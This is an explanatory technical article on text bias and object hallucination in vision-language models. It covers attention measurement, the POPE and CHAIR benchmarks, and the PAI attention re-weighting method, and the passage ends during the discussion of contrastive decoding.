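# Reducing text bias in vision-language models by changing attention, and testing whether it works

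## Vision-language models, attention and text bias

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that accepts images as well as text. It converts an image into a series of vectors, processes them alongside the text prompt, and writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time. VLMs caption photographs, read charts and answer questions about pictures. Many papers call them large vision-language models (LVLMs) or multimodal large language models (MLLMs).

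Vision-language models sometimes answer according to the wording of the prompt, or what is usually true of the world, when the image shows something else. Researchers call this error text bias. Some proposed remedies change attention, the operation by which a model combines information from different parts of its input. Attention re-weighting changes the attention weights while a trained model runs. Dual attention computes attention over the image and over the text separately, then adds the results.

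### From an image to an answer

Much of this research uses LLaVA or models with the same design. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, presents it as a minimal template made up of an image encoder, a language model, and a small network that joins them.

Suppose a user gives a vision-language model an edited photograph of a blue banana on a white plate and asks, "What color is the banana?" In LLaVA-1.5, described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), the image first goes to an encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give matching images and texts similar vectors. The encoder takes the image at 336 by 336 pixels, cuts it into a grid of 24 by 24 patches and produces one vector for each, 576 in all. Information can pass between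 any two patches inside the encoder, so the vector for a piece of banana also contains some information about its surroundings.

A two-layer network called the projector then maps each vector to the length that the language model uses for words. *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes a configuration in which each vector goes from 1,024 numbers to 5,120. The resulting vectors are the image tokens. A token is one position in the model's input sequence, and it carries either a word or part of one (a text token) or a piece of the image (an image token).

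The model combines image and text tokens into a single sequence, typically with the opening of the prompt first, then the image, the question, and the text generated so far. *Paying More Attention to Image* (Liu, Zheng and Chen, 2024) counts 576 image tokens and 21 instruction tokens in its LLaVA experiments, so nearly all the input tokens are image tokens.

The sequence passes through the language model's decoder layers. The seven-billion-parameter version has 32 of them, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). In each layer, attention brings information to a position from other positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms the result at each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the model picks a token ("Blue",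 if it answers correctly), appends it to the sequence and repeats the process.

Information from the image therefore has to reach that final position to affect the answer, and attention is the only operation in the decoder that moves information between positions. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) traced this route in LLaVA-1.5. They used photographs with one fairly small target object and replaced the image tokens covering the object and the tokens right next to them, about 33 of the 576, with an average vector. The model then failed to mention the object in 72% of the cases where it had mentioned it before. Replacing a similar number of random tokens caused fewer failures. By blocking attention between chosen positions, they also found that the model extracts the object information in its middle to late layers.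 These results are a good reason to try intervening on attention.

### Attention, with a worked row

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer architecture, define attention as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

Learned matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of Q, K and V. The dot product of one position's query with another's key measures how well the two match. Dot products tend to grow with d, the number of entries in a query or key. They are divided by √d because very large ones would push the softmax into a region where training signals almost vanish.

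The scaled score between two positions is the attention logit. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum over the row, which gives the attention weights. These weights are all positive and sum to 1, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a row as a probability vector over the tokens a position reads from. A mask sets the logits for later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero, so image tokens that come before the question cannot receive information from it.

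Here is an attention row for a four-token sequence. The query is the last text token, and the logits are invented.

| Token | Attention logit | e to that power | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of sequence | 3 | 20.09 | 0.64 |
| Image token (banana) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.09 |
| Image token (plate) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Last text token | 2 | 7.39 | 0.24 |

The two image tokens together receive 0.12 of the attention, which is this position's image attention share. The start token receives 0.64, although it carries almost no content. Such a token is called an attention sink, and real models have them too.

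The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose each value has just two entries, support for "blue" and support for "yellow". The banana token has the value (4, 0), the last text token has (0, 2), and the other two have (0, 0). The output is then (0.35, 0.47), so yellow has more support. Adding 1 to both image logits changes the weights to 0.53, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.20. The image attention share rises to 0.27 and the output becomes (0.79, 0.39), so blue now has more support. The weights of the start token and the text token fell, although their logits stayed the same, because the weights in the row must sum to 1.

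This example shows why attention re-weighting is appealing, but it was constructed to work. A real model runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel in every layer. Its values do not divide neatly into blue and yellow, and later layers can undo what earlier ones contributed.

### Text bias and its two sources

A model shows text bias when it answers from text or learned associations even though the image supports a different answer. *V-FAT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark for measuring this bias, traces it to two sources.

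One is the language prior, which is what the model expects from its training, whatever the image shows. Text overwhelmingly describes bananas as yellow, so a model may answer "yellow" to the picture of the blue one. The way these systems are built gives some reason to expect this. According to Neo and colleagues, the language model accounts for more than 95% of LLaVA-1.5's parameters, and it had learned from large amounts of text before it received any image. *Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) offers a theoretical argument that the imbalance between text-only and image-text training data may produce a preference for text, though the argument holds only under specific assumptions.

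The other source is instruction bias, in which the model follows a misleading statement in the prompt even though the image contradicts it. If a user shows the model a yellow banana and writes "The banana in this picture is green. How ripe is it?", it may reply that the banana is unripe. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training that makes models follow instructions, which also encourages them to agree with a user's mistaken view. Deng and colleagues test a practical case, in which a model must identify a webpage's brand from a screenshot and the page's HTML code. The creator of a phishing site can put another company's name in the code, and the model may then report that name instead of the brand in the screenshot.

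The two sources can also both contradict the image, as when the prompt says that the blue banana is yellow. Some models resist this much better than others. The twelve models that Wang and colleagues tested scored between 40% and 95% on multiple-choice questions of this kind.

A model can answer a question about an image wrongly without being biased toward text. If a blue banana is tiny or blurred, the encoder may have lost its color, and changing attention cannot recover it. Deng and colleagues control for this by collecting the model's answer from the image alone, from the accompanying text alone, and from both. If the model answers "blue" from the image alone and "yellow" when a false description is added, the color was available to the model and the text overrode it. This control works less well for language priors, which are stored in the model's weights and so also affect the image-only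 answer.

Wang and colleagues instead sort wrong answers into trap answers, which match what the text or the prior suggests, and other errors. In open-ended responses, other errors were about twice as common as trap answers. Even a trap answer is ambiguous, since a model that cannot identify a color may give the usual one.

Object hallucination, naming an object that is not in the image, overlaps with text bias but can have other causes. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, identify two main causes: misclassifying what is visible and relying too heavily on language priors. A better image encoder could therefore reduce object hallucination without reducing text bias. In one example, a captioning system described a plate of food "with broccoli and a fork", though there was no fork. A model that predicted objects from the image alone predicted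 a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. A language model that predicted the next word from the preceding words alone ranked "fork" first. The error therefore seems to come from a language prior, whereas an invented carrot would have suggested a visual mistake. When they compared variants of one system, the variants that hallucinated more made errors closer to the language model's predictions.

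Text bias is older than VLMs built on large language models. It earlier affected the much smaller networks used for visual question answering, the task of answering free-form questions about images. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is" in the leading dataset. Always answering "yes" to questions beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%. A system that received only the question reached 48% accuracy on the whole dataset, compared with 60% for the best system that also received the image.

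They addressed this by changing the data. For each question, workers looked through 24 similar images for one with a different answer, so that a model could not answer correctly for both images from the question alone. Without retraining, the best system's accuracy fell from 60% to 54% when tested on the balanced set. Workers could not find a suitable image for 22% of the questions, for example when they needed a banana that was not yellow.

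### POPE and CHAIR

Papers that propose attention methods mostly report two benchmarks, both of which measure object hallucination.

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) comes from Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. It consists of questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?", to which the model replies yes or no. The original version takes 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labeled objects, and has six questions for each, three about objects that are present and three about absent ones. The absent objects come from one of three procedures, which define the splits:

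- **Random:** any object that is not in the image.
- **Popular:** the objects most frequent in the whole dataset that this image lacks.
- **Adversarial:** the objects that most often appear together with those in the image, but are absent from it. For a desk with a laptop and a keyboard, the question might be about a mouse.

Li and colleagues chose the harder splits because the models they examined tended to invent such objects. About half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten most common in MSCOCO. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), a method paper, describes the adversarial split as targeting reliance on language priors. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes an extended version of POPE that adds images from two more datasets and has 27,000 questions. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal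 Attention Drifts* (2026) was still using the benchmark in September 2026.

The main POPE score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). A model that always answers "yes" scores 66.7. When Liu and colleagues released the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, it scored 87.3 on the random split, 86.1 on the popular split and 84.2 on the adversarial split.

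CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced, applies to captions that a model writes freely. It checks the objects in each caption against the image's object labels and human-written captions, using 80 MSCOCO categories and a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person. It has two forms, one per object and one per caption, and lower is better in both:

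$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}},\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}.$$

Rohrbach and colleagues give two captions for a photograph of a woman on the phone. One, "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", mentions three objects, including a hallucinated bench. The other mentions only two objects, the woman and the cell phone, and both are in the photograph. If one model had written both captions, its CHAIR_i would be 1/5 (20%) and its CHAIR_s would be 1/2 (50%).

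Liu and colleagues, in *Paying More Attention to Image*, reason that a model relies less on language priors as it pays more attention to the image. The toy row above behaves that way. Tests still need to establish whether a model answers from the image when a method moves its attention there. Neither POPE nor CHAIR includes a false statement about the image in the prompt. Wang and colleagues, who mention both attention re-weighting and dual attention, argue that judging such methods requires a test that isolates the conflict between image and text.

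## How attention to image tokens is measured, and what the measurements show

Most methods that change attention are based on the observation that image tokens receive little of the attention weight while a vision-language model writes its answer. In LLaVA-1.5, this is true of nearly every layer. Low attention does not necessarily mean that the model ignores the image, and some of the numbers researchers use to show low attention depend on how many tokens the image has.

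### Image attention share by head, layer and step

LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so each token it generates involves 1,024 attention rows. Every row has its own image attention share. For head h in layer l at generation step t, the share is

$$s_t^{(l,h)}=\sum_{j\in V}A_t^{(l,h)}(j),$$

where V is the set of image positions and A(j) is the weight that the position producing the next token gives to position j. Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Modality Bias in LVLMs*, call this the visual attention ratio, and they compute a textual ratio in the same way over the text of the prompt.

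There are too many numbers per token (1,024) to read individually, so papers average them. *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time* (Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi, 2026) averages over all heads and layers, which leaves one share for each generated token. Other papers average over heads but keep the layers separate. Both methods can hide a head that attends strongly to the image. If one head in a layer gives the image 90% of its weight and the other 31 give it 1% each, the layer's average is 3.8%, and the layer seems to hardly attend to the image. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2026) also records the maximum across heads.

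The share of attention that goes to text also depends on what counts as text. Besides the user's question, the sequence contains a system prompt (a fixed opening, typically an instruction to be a helpful assistant), formatting markers, the start token and the answer so far. A claim that text receives most of the attention can refer to any of these.

### High in the first layers, then low

*Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) gives the clearest figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B, measured on 500 random samples of the LLaVA instruction-tuning data. The share of attention from text positions to the image, averaged over heads, was 0.68 in the first layer (layer 0). It fell to 0.07 by layer 4 and settled near 0.04 after layer 18. In *When Images Speak Louder*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same steep fall in the same model, with a slight rise in the last layers. They also found that the system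 prompt received more attention than the question, although the question specifies what to look for. According to *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026), redundant late-layer attention to system tokens persists in LLaVA-NeXT 7B, a successor to LLaVA-1.5 with better training data and higher image resolution.

In an early study, *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that text tokens received more than 90% of the attention even when image tokens outnumbered them. Most of that attention went to special tokens with no content of their own, and little went to the question. The pattern looked much the same when they replaced the image with random noise or removed it.

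Zhang and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both saw the image share fall as the answer grew longer. Part of this fall occurs because the added text tokens take a share of the attention. Suppose the image holds 30% of a row and 60 text tokens hold the other 70%. If the model then writes 60 more tokens that attract as much attention on average as the earlier text did, the image share becomes 0.30/(0.30 + 1.40), or 18%, without any change in the image logits.

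The fall in attention to the image is also uneven. Gupta and colleagues gave four models from the LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL families a photograph of a fruit and an unrelated math puzzle, and asked them to name the fruit and then solve the puzzle. Attention to the image peaked at the fruit's name and dropped during the math. When they reversed the order of the tasks for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the peak moved to the end of the answer. Asking two questions about one chart produced two peaks. So a decline in the image's share of attention during a long caption may partly reflect which words the model is writing at that point.

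Newer models distribute attention to the image differently across layers. Sammani and Deligiannis studied eight models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL-3.5 and Molmo2 families on problems that require long written reasoning. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declined, as in the older models, but it was strongest in the middle layers and weaker in the first and last. Their layer plots show the strongest head, whereas the LLaVA-1.5 figures average over heads, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the models themselves. Either way, a method tuned to the layer profile of LLaVA-1.5 may not suit a current model.

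### Attention sinks

The weights in a row must sum to 1, so a head has to assign all its weight even when no token holds useful information. In trained models, much of this weight goes to attention sinks. Gupta and colleagues found that the first token of the sequence took about 0.3 of all attention in LLaVA-OneVision-7B. When they blocked every later position from reading that token, accuracy on naming the fruit rose from 64.9% to 71.1%, which shows that the model could do without it.

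An attention sink at the start token complicates any comparison between attention to the image and attention to text. The start token is a text token by position, so its weight is counted as attention to text, even though it contains no information about the question. A model with a large sink can therefore have a low image share and still attend to the image more than to the user's words.

Images also contain attention sinks. In *Disentangling Semantic Attention from Structural Bias in the Attention Manifold*, Jiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) review earlier work that found these sinks mostly in uninformative background regions, and argue that the sinks belong to a wider pattern. They define the structural part of attention as the text-to-image attention map averaged over all text tokens, so it is the same for every token. In LLaVA-NeXT, this fixed pattern was especially strong in the first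 two layers, where text tokens attended mostly to the same image positions, whatever the text.

LLaVA-1.5 gives the image most of its attention in those layers. If this older model behaves similarly, some of the high share of attention it gives the image in early layers is as uninformative as the weight on the start token. Attention sinks can therefore inflate either side of the comparison.

### Why per-token ratios mislead

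Some papers divide by the number of tokens before comparing. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, define a modality dominance index,

$$\text{MDI}=\frac{A_T/|T|}{A_O/|O|}=\frac{A_T}{A_O}\cdot\frac{|O|}{|T|},$$

where A_T and A_O are the total attention to text tokens and to other tokens, and |T| and |O| are the numbers of each. A value above 1 means that the average text token receives more attention than the average image token, which they call text dominance. A companion measure, the attention efficiency index, divides the text's share of attention by its share of the tokens. Some of their results for the dominance index follow.

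| Model | Input | First two layers | Middle two layers | Last two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Image | 1.58 | 10.23 | 17.37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Image | 2.26 | 21.12 | 33.10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Video | 10.72 | 74.13 | 86.95 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | Video | 19.14 | 140.10 | 157.53 |

A ratio of 157 doesn't necessarily mean that the model almost ignores the video, because the factor |O|/|T| in the second form of the equation depends only on token counts. If 60 text tokens receive 70% of the attention and 576 image tokens receive 30%, the ratio is 22.4. If the image is then supplied at twice the width and height, as 2,304 tokens, and the attention shares stay the same, the ratio rises to 89.6. The efficiency index has the same weakness and rises from 7.4 to 27.6.

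The index can indicate text dominance even when the image has most of the attention. If the image gets 80% of the weight and the text 20%, with 576 image tokens and 60 text tokens as before, the ratio is still 2.4. A low weight per image token would also be expected in a model that works well, since many patches show the same wall or sky and the model needs only a few of them.

*Diagnosing the Curse*, by He, Liao and colleagues, calls this the scaling paradox. Raising the resolution makes per-token metrics show extreme text dominance because it increases the number of image tokens they divide by. The paper tested Qwen2.5-VL on images from 112 by 112 to 896 by 896 pixels, a 64-fold increase in area. Its replacement metric analyzes attention within bands of similar token count and gives more weight to the layers that drive correct predictions. This metric removed the spurious growth and leveled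 off at the resolutions where extra detail stopped helping the model.

Wu and colleagues instead argue that redundant tokens dilute attention and so cause text dominance. They kept the text constant and repeated the non-text part of the input five or ten times, using audio, time series and graphs. With tenfold repetition, the late-layer ratio rose from 1.16 to 8.70 in an audio model and from 3.52 to 16.25 in a time-series model. But tenfold repetition multiplies |O|/|T| by ten, so the ratio would have risen tenfold even if the attention shares had not changed. It rose only 7.5-fold in the audio model and 4.6-fold in the time-series model, so by their own definition the repeated input gained attention relative to the text. In the time-series model, the repeated input's total attention roughly doubled relative to the text's.

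The same arithmetic applies to the remedy they propose, which compresses the image into fewer tokens. In LLaVA-7B, compression lowered the ratio from 10.23 to 0.86. Keeping 48 of 576 image tokens would lower it that much even if both shares of attention didn't change. Compression may help a model for other reasons, but a drop in this ratio is not evidence that the model relies more on the image.

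### Causes proposed for the low share

The most familiar explanation is that models are trained on more text-only data than image-text data. Zhang and colleagues argue that limited image-text training adapts the shallow layers, while the deeper layers still behave like those of a text-only model and give little attention to image tokens, on which they have had little training. This explanation fits the fall in attention to image tokens across layers in LLaVA-1.5, but it fits the middle-layer peak in newer models less well. Zhang and colleagues also did not test it directly by training otherwise identical models on different amounts of image-text data.

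Another possible explanation is a preference for nearby tokens. Many language models encode position by rotating queries and keys, which makes each attention logit depend partly on the distance between two tokens. The image usually comes before the question and gets farther away as the answer grows. Jiao and colleagues hypothesize that small asymmetries from this encoding could become fixed positional preferences. In the reversed fruit task, attention to the image peaked after the model had solved the puzzle, so distance alone does not determine how much attention the image gets. But those answers had at most 25 tokens, so they are weak evidence about long captions.

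Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MaLoRA*, measured how much image keys differ from text keys in LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. If the keys differ, the decoder's queries may match text keys better than image keys, because the queries come mostly from language training. The paper uses maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. The distance was 0.57 to 0.95 between image and text keys, compared with 0.01 to 0.09 between two sets of keys of the same kind.

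The separation is well measured, but its effect on attention is inferred. Even when two groups of keys lie far apart, either one could match a given query better. The figures also come from decoder layer 1, close to where the image receives its largest share of attention in LLaVA-1.5. Zheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning designed to bring the keys together improved benchmark scores, but the training also changed other things, so the result does not show that closer keys caused the improvement.

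A further argument concerns what training rewards. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the best possible model with the best one that ignores the image. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. They prove that the gap between the two models' expected training losses is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}-\mathcal{L}^{*}=H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid Q,V)=I(A;V\mid Q).$$

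H is entropy, which measures uncertainty about the answer, and I is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose 95% of training questions about a banana's color have the answer "yellow", the other 5% share a single answer, and the image always shows which answer is correct. A model that ignores the image then misses only 0.29 bits of information per question, compared with a full bit if the two answers were equally common.

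The proof is sound, but how small the gap is in practice remains an open question. For 46.1% of the questions across ten domains, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. This count is lenient, since any of the five could get lucky. Seeing the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points depending on the domain, so learning to use images would help a model substantially in some domains. Ahmed and colleagues say that these counts do not estimate the gap. Because the proof concerns outputs, it shows that a model could ignore the image and still do almost as well in training, but not where such a model's attention would go.

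In *The Unseen Bias*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) propose another cause. Image tokens enter the decoder with much larger norms (vector lengths) than text tokens, so each layer's update changes them less. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* offers some indirect support, reporting that image-token vectors in LLaVA-1.5 had a cosine similarity of at least 0.92 from one layer to the next. But the vectors could also change slowly because they need little further processing.

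These explanations are compatible, and no experiment so far has measured how much each contributes.

### Does a low share mean that the model ignores the image?

Liu, Zheng and Chen took the low share as a reason to raise attention to every image token. They also pointed to "text inertia", in which a model writes the same hallucinated description even after the image is removed. But an attention weight may be a poor measure of how much a token matters, because the value vector it multiplies may carry almost no information or a great deal. *How Vision Becomes Language* (Wu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) reviews earlier research on text models, which found that attention weights can correlate weakly with other measures of a token's importance and that different attention patterns can lead to similar predictions.

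In LLaVA-1.5, image tokens receive on average only a few percent of the attention in the middle to late layers. Neo and colleagues found that the model extracts object information in these layers, so that small share is evidently enough to identify an object.

By the time a model answers, much of its information about the image may also be in text positions. Wu, Zhang and Zhou tested this in LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B on six kinds of visual question. At each layer, they divided the information about the answer into four parts: information available only from the image positions, only from the question positions, from either, or only by combining the two. Information unique to the image positions peaked early. In the final layer, about 82% of the information about the answer was unique to the question positions and about 6% to the image positions.

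The 82% measures where the information is, and that information could have come from the image or from a language prior. To test which, the researchers stopped the question positions from attending to the image tokens. More information then stayed in the image positions, and the effect was strongest in the tasks that depended most on vision. This supports the idea that image content moves into the text positions. The percentages are approximate because the method averages all positions of one kind into a single vector before estimating anything.

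Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of transfer by blocking attention in two ways when a model names the fruit. The first block stopped only the current position from attending to the image. The second also cut off the positions in between, which could have picked up image content and passed it on.

| Model | Accuracy with no block | Current position blocked | All routes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
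| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 64.9% | 33.4% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.3% | 46.7% | 28.5% |

The difference between the last two columns reflects image content that reached the answer through other positions, which the current position's image attention share does not measure. The smallest model, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, did worse under the partial block, when it more often denied seeing a fruit or gave a word from the math puzzle. With all routes blocked, LLaVA-OneVision-7B labeled 104 of 179 strawberry photographs "banana", reflecting its language prior in the absence of image information. Blocking the image during the words leading up to the fruit's name did no harm, so a low image attention share at those words would not have been a concern.

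Sammani and Deligiannis deleted all the image tokens partway through the answer. On WeMath, a set of visual math problems, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 72.3% with the image tokens kept, 64.6% when they were deleted after 50 generated tokens, and 71.7% when they were deleted after 200. Deletion after 200 tokens did more harm to Qwen3-VL-32B on LogicVista, a test of visual logic, where its score fell from 51.6% to 46.0%. Some answers end before the deletion point and so never lose the image, which makes late deletion look less harmful than it is.

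A similar test removed image tokens from the later layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers. The model still scored 70.5% on WeMath without image tokens in roughly the last ten layers, but its score fell to 52.1% when the removal started five layers earlier. The model had already extracted the relevant image information before the last layers, so a low share of attention to image tokens in those layers is not a sign of text bias.

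If low image attention caused hallucination, hallucinated outputs should show less image attention than faithful ones. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts*, tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B with 1,000 faithful and 1,000 hallucinated samples. They averaged the share of attention on image tokens across all layers and heads, once for the latest position and once over the last 32 text positions. Neither average was significantly lower in the hallucinated samples, and the distributions for the two groups largely overlapped.

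Attention to the system prompt separated hallucinated from faithful samples better than attention to the image did. Its AUC was 0.82, so a randomly chosen hallucinated sample scored higher than a randomly chosen faithful one 82% of the time (chance is 50%). The comparison is uneven because they weighted each head's attention to the system prompt by how well it separated these same samples, but took a plain average across heads for the image. That average would hide a few informative heads, as in the layer with one attentive head. Their definition of the system prompt also includes the start of the sequence, where attention sinks tend to form. The result is evidence against total image attention as an explanation of hallucination, but it doesn't show whether particular heads attend too little to the image.

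Zheng and Zhang found that the balance of attention between text and image differed by type of error. In LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat, wrong yes-or-no answers about objects came with a lot of attention to the text and little to the image, as the usual account predicts. When the models hallucinated objects in captions, attention was concentrated on the image, with too little on the instruction text. Raising image attention would make the imbalance in these captions worse. However, the two kinds of error come from different tasks, and attention varies with the task even when the answer is right, so some of the difference may be unrelated to hallucination.

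Attention share is more informative when it changes within an answer. Gupta and colleagues gave models an image and a caption that disagreed about a spatial relation, such as which way a zebra was facing, and asked them to state both the image's version and the caption's. Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended most to the image when stating the image's version and most to the caption when stating the caption's, and it got both right 50.7% of the time. LLaVA-OneVision-7B attended mainly to the caption in both places and got both right 21.3% of the time. The two models differ in many other ways, but LLaVA-OneVision's low image share occurred at the word that had to come from the image, and blocking experiments suggest that attention to the image matters there.

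## Raising attention to every image token at inference

If a model hallucinates because it gives the image too little attention, an obvious remedy is to raise that attention while the model runs. Liu and colleagues proposed a way to do this, PAI (Pay Attention to Image), in *Paying More Attention to Image*. PAI needs no training and has two stages. The first raises the attention logits of all image tokens. The second corrects the model's output scores by subtracting the scores it gives without the image.

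Some methods added to attention logits before PAI did. *Prompt Highlighter* (2023) raised attention to parts of the input that a user had marked, and PAI's released code builds on it. *IBD* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, early 2024) added the same constant to every image logit, but used the altered model only as a comparison for correcting the ordinary one. PAI writes its answer with the altered model, and the amount it adds depends on each logit.

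### Text inertia

Liu and colleagues first had three open models, LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra, describe images, and used CHAIR to identify the hallucinated objects. For each hallucinated object, they removed the image, kept the instruction and the text written before the object, and let the model continue. They then used GPT-4 to check whether the first ten new tokens mentioned the same object.

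Suppose a model has described a plate of food "with broccoli and a fork", and there is no fork. The model is then run again without the image, on only the words up to "and a". If it writes "fork" again, the words alone were enough to produce the error. Liu and colleagues call this text inertia, and they found it in a substantial share of the hallucinations.

The result shows that the preceding text can produce the object, but the model may still have used the image the first time. Correctly named objects would often reappear without the image too. After "a desk with a computer and a", the word "keyboard" is a good guess whether or not the photograph contains one. Zhu, Ji and colleagues call such a guess benign when it is right. The experiment did not measure how often correct objects reappear, so it can't show that text inertia is typical of hallucinations in particular. The model had also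 seen the image when it wrote the retained text, so those words still describe the scene.

Text inertia is a form of language prior in which the model's own earlier words influence the next word it generates. No user made a false statement in the experiment, so it provides no evidence about instruction bias.

### The edit, step by step

PAI changes one attention row at a time, the row of the position that is about to produce the next token. In every head of the chosen layers, it works as follows:

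1. Compute the attention logits of the row as usual.
2. At each image position, replace the logit x with x + α|x|, where α is a fixed positive number. Leave the other logits alone.
3. Apply softmax to the whole row and combine the values with the new weights.

The process repeats for each new token.

The edit skips the first layers. Liu and colleagues noticed that the attention sink at the start token is weak there and strengthens once the token vectors stop changing much between layers. They took a strong sink as a sign that a head has spare attention. The start token is uninformative because the mask lets it attend only to itself, as *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) explains. The example commands in PAI's code apply the edit from layer 2 to layer 32, so it skips very few layers.

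Here is the edit on an invented row with a start token, three text tokens and four image tokens, for α = 0.5.

| Tokens | Logit of each | Total weight before | Edited logit | Total weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 4 | 62.3% | 4 | 57.7% |
| Three text tokens | 2 | 25.3% | 2 | 23.4% |
| Four image tokens | 1 | 12.4% | 1.5 | 18.9% |

The image attention share rises by 6.5 percentage points. Softmax shrinks all the unedited weights by the same factor, so the start token, which started with more weight, loses 4.6 points and the text tokens lose only 1.9. In a row with a large sink, most of the extra attention therefore comes from the start token, and the words keep nearly all of their weight, even though the edit is meant to weaken language priors.

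Methods that work on the attention distribution are also incompatible with FlashAttention, a widely used fast implementation of attention, because it does not output attention weights, as *Tell Model Where to Look* points out (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

### What the absolute value does

Adding b to a logit x multiplies the token's unnormalized weight, e^x, by e^b. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this fact to strengthen instructions with a fixed b. In PAI, b is α|x|:

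$$e^{x+\alpha|x|}=e^{\alpha|x|}\,e^{x}.$$

The multiplier depends on the logit's absolute value. With α = 0.5, an image token with a logit of either 4 or −4 has its unnormalized weight multiplied by 7.4, even though the token at −4 would otherwise get very little weight. A token with a logit of 0 gets no boost.

Liu and colleagues describe the edit as amplifying the model's original attention, so that heads with low attention values receive less intervention. This holds only for positive logits. A positive logit becomes (1 + α)x, which widens the gaps between image tokens and concentrates attention on those that already received the most. A negative logit becomes (1 − α)x, which narrows the gaps and spreads attention. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* describes PAI as scaling image weights by 1.5 before softmax. This is the same operation for positive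 logits, but multiplying a negative logit by 1.5 would lower the token's attention.

A second consequence concerns the overall level of the row. Adding a constant c to every logit leaves ordinary softmax unchanged, because the factor e^c appears in both the numerator and the denominator:

$$\frac{e^{x_i+c}}{\sum_j e^{x_j+c}}=\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

*CounterCount* (2026), which boosts attention to chosen image regions, likewise notes that, for its own edit, a factor applied to all tokens cancels out. PAI's boost, however, becomes α|x + c|, which depends on c. The table shows the invented row again, shifted by different constants before the edit.

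| Constant added to every logit | Image logit | Image share before the edit | Image share after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2 | 12.4% | 27.8% |
| −1 | 0 | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| 0 | 1 | 12.4% | 18.9% |
| +3 | 4 | 12.4% | 51.1% |

All four rows describe the same attention, so the unedited model would behave identically in all of them. But the same α does nothing in one row and quadruples the image share in another. The training loss depends on the logits only through the softmax, which does not change when the same constant is added to every logit, so the loss does not determine their overall level. There is therefore no particular reason to expect an α that works in one model to work in another.

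### Subtracting the answer without the image

PAI's second stage is a form of contrastive decoding. The model runs twice for each new token, once with the image and once with the image altered or removed. The second run shows what the model would say from the text and its language prior. Subtracting some of its scores favors tokens that the image supports. If z(y) is the output score of token y, the general formula is

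$$z_{\text{new}}(y)=(1+\lambda)\,z(y\mid\text{image})-\lambda\,z(y\mid\text{altered image}),$$

where λ sets the strength of the correction and λ = 0 gives the ordinary model.

The best-known version for vision-language models is visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which Leng, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023). VCD adds random noise to the image. In one demonstration, models had to give the color of a black banana. As the noise increased, "black" became less probable and the models favored "yellow" and "green", the usual colors of bananas.

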